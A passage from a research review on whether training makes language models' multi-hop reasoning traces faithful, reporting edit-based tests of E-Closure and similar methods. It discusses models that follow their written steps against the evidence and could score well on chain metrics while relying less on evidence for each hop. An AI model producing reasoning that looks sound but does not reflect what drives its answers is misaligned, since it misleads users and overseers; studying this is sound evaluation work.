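Chu and colleagues came closer to a direct test. On 286 questions they hadn't used to update the models, they edited a piece of evidence and checked whether the model then assigned a higher probability to the matching step. E-Closure's success rate was only 1.7 points higher than the untrained models' and no better than the other methods trained on edited examples.

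The link from trace to answer improved much more. When Chu and colleagues edited the written steps, the trained model preferred the answer that matched the edited steps every time, an increase of 25.4 points over the untrained models. The passages still supported the original answer, so the trained model followed its written steps even when the evidence contradicted them. This makes the trace a better guide to the answer, but it also makes a mistake in the trace more likely to affect the answer.

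As with other tests that edit the passages, a model could pass the evidence test without needing every hop. None of the main experiments on CRAFT, Search-Align, E-Closure, PiCA or PRO-Step measured whether answers depended on each hop after training. An evaluator could measure this by comparing the Behavioral Necessity Rate before and after training. If the rate fell while the chain scores rose, the model would be writing better chains but relying less on the evidence for each hop.
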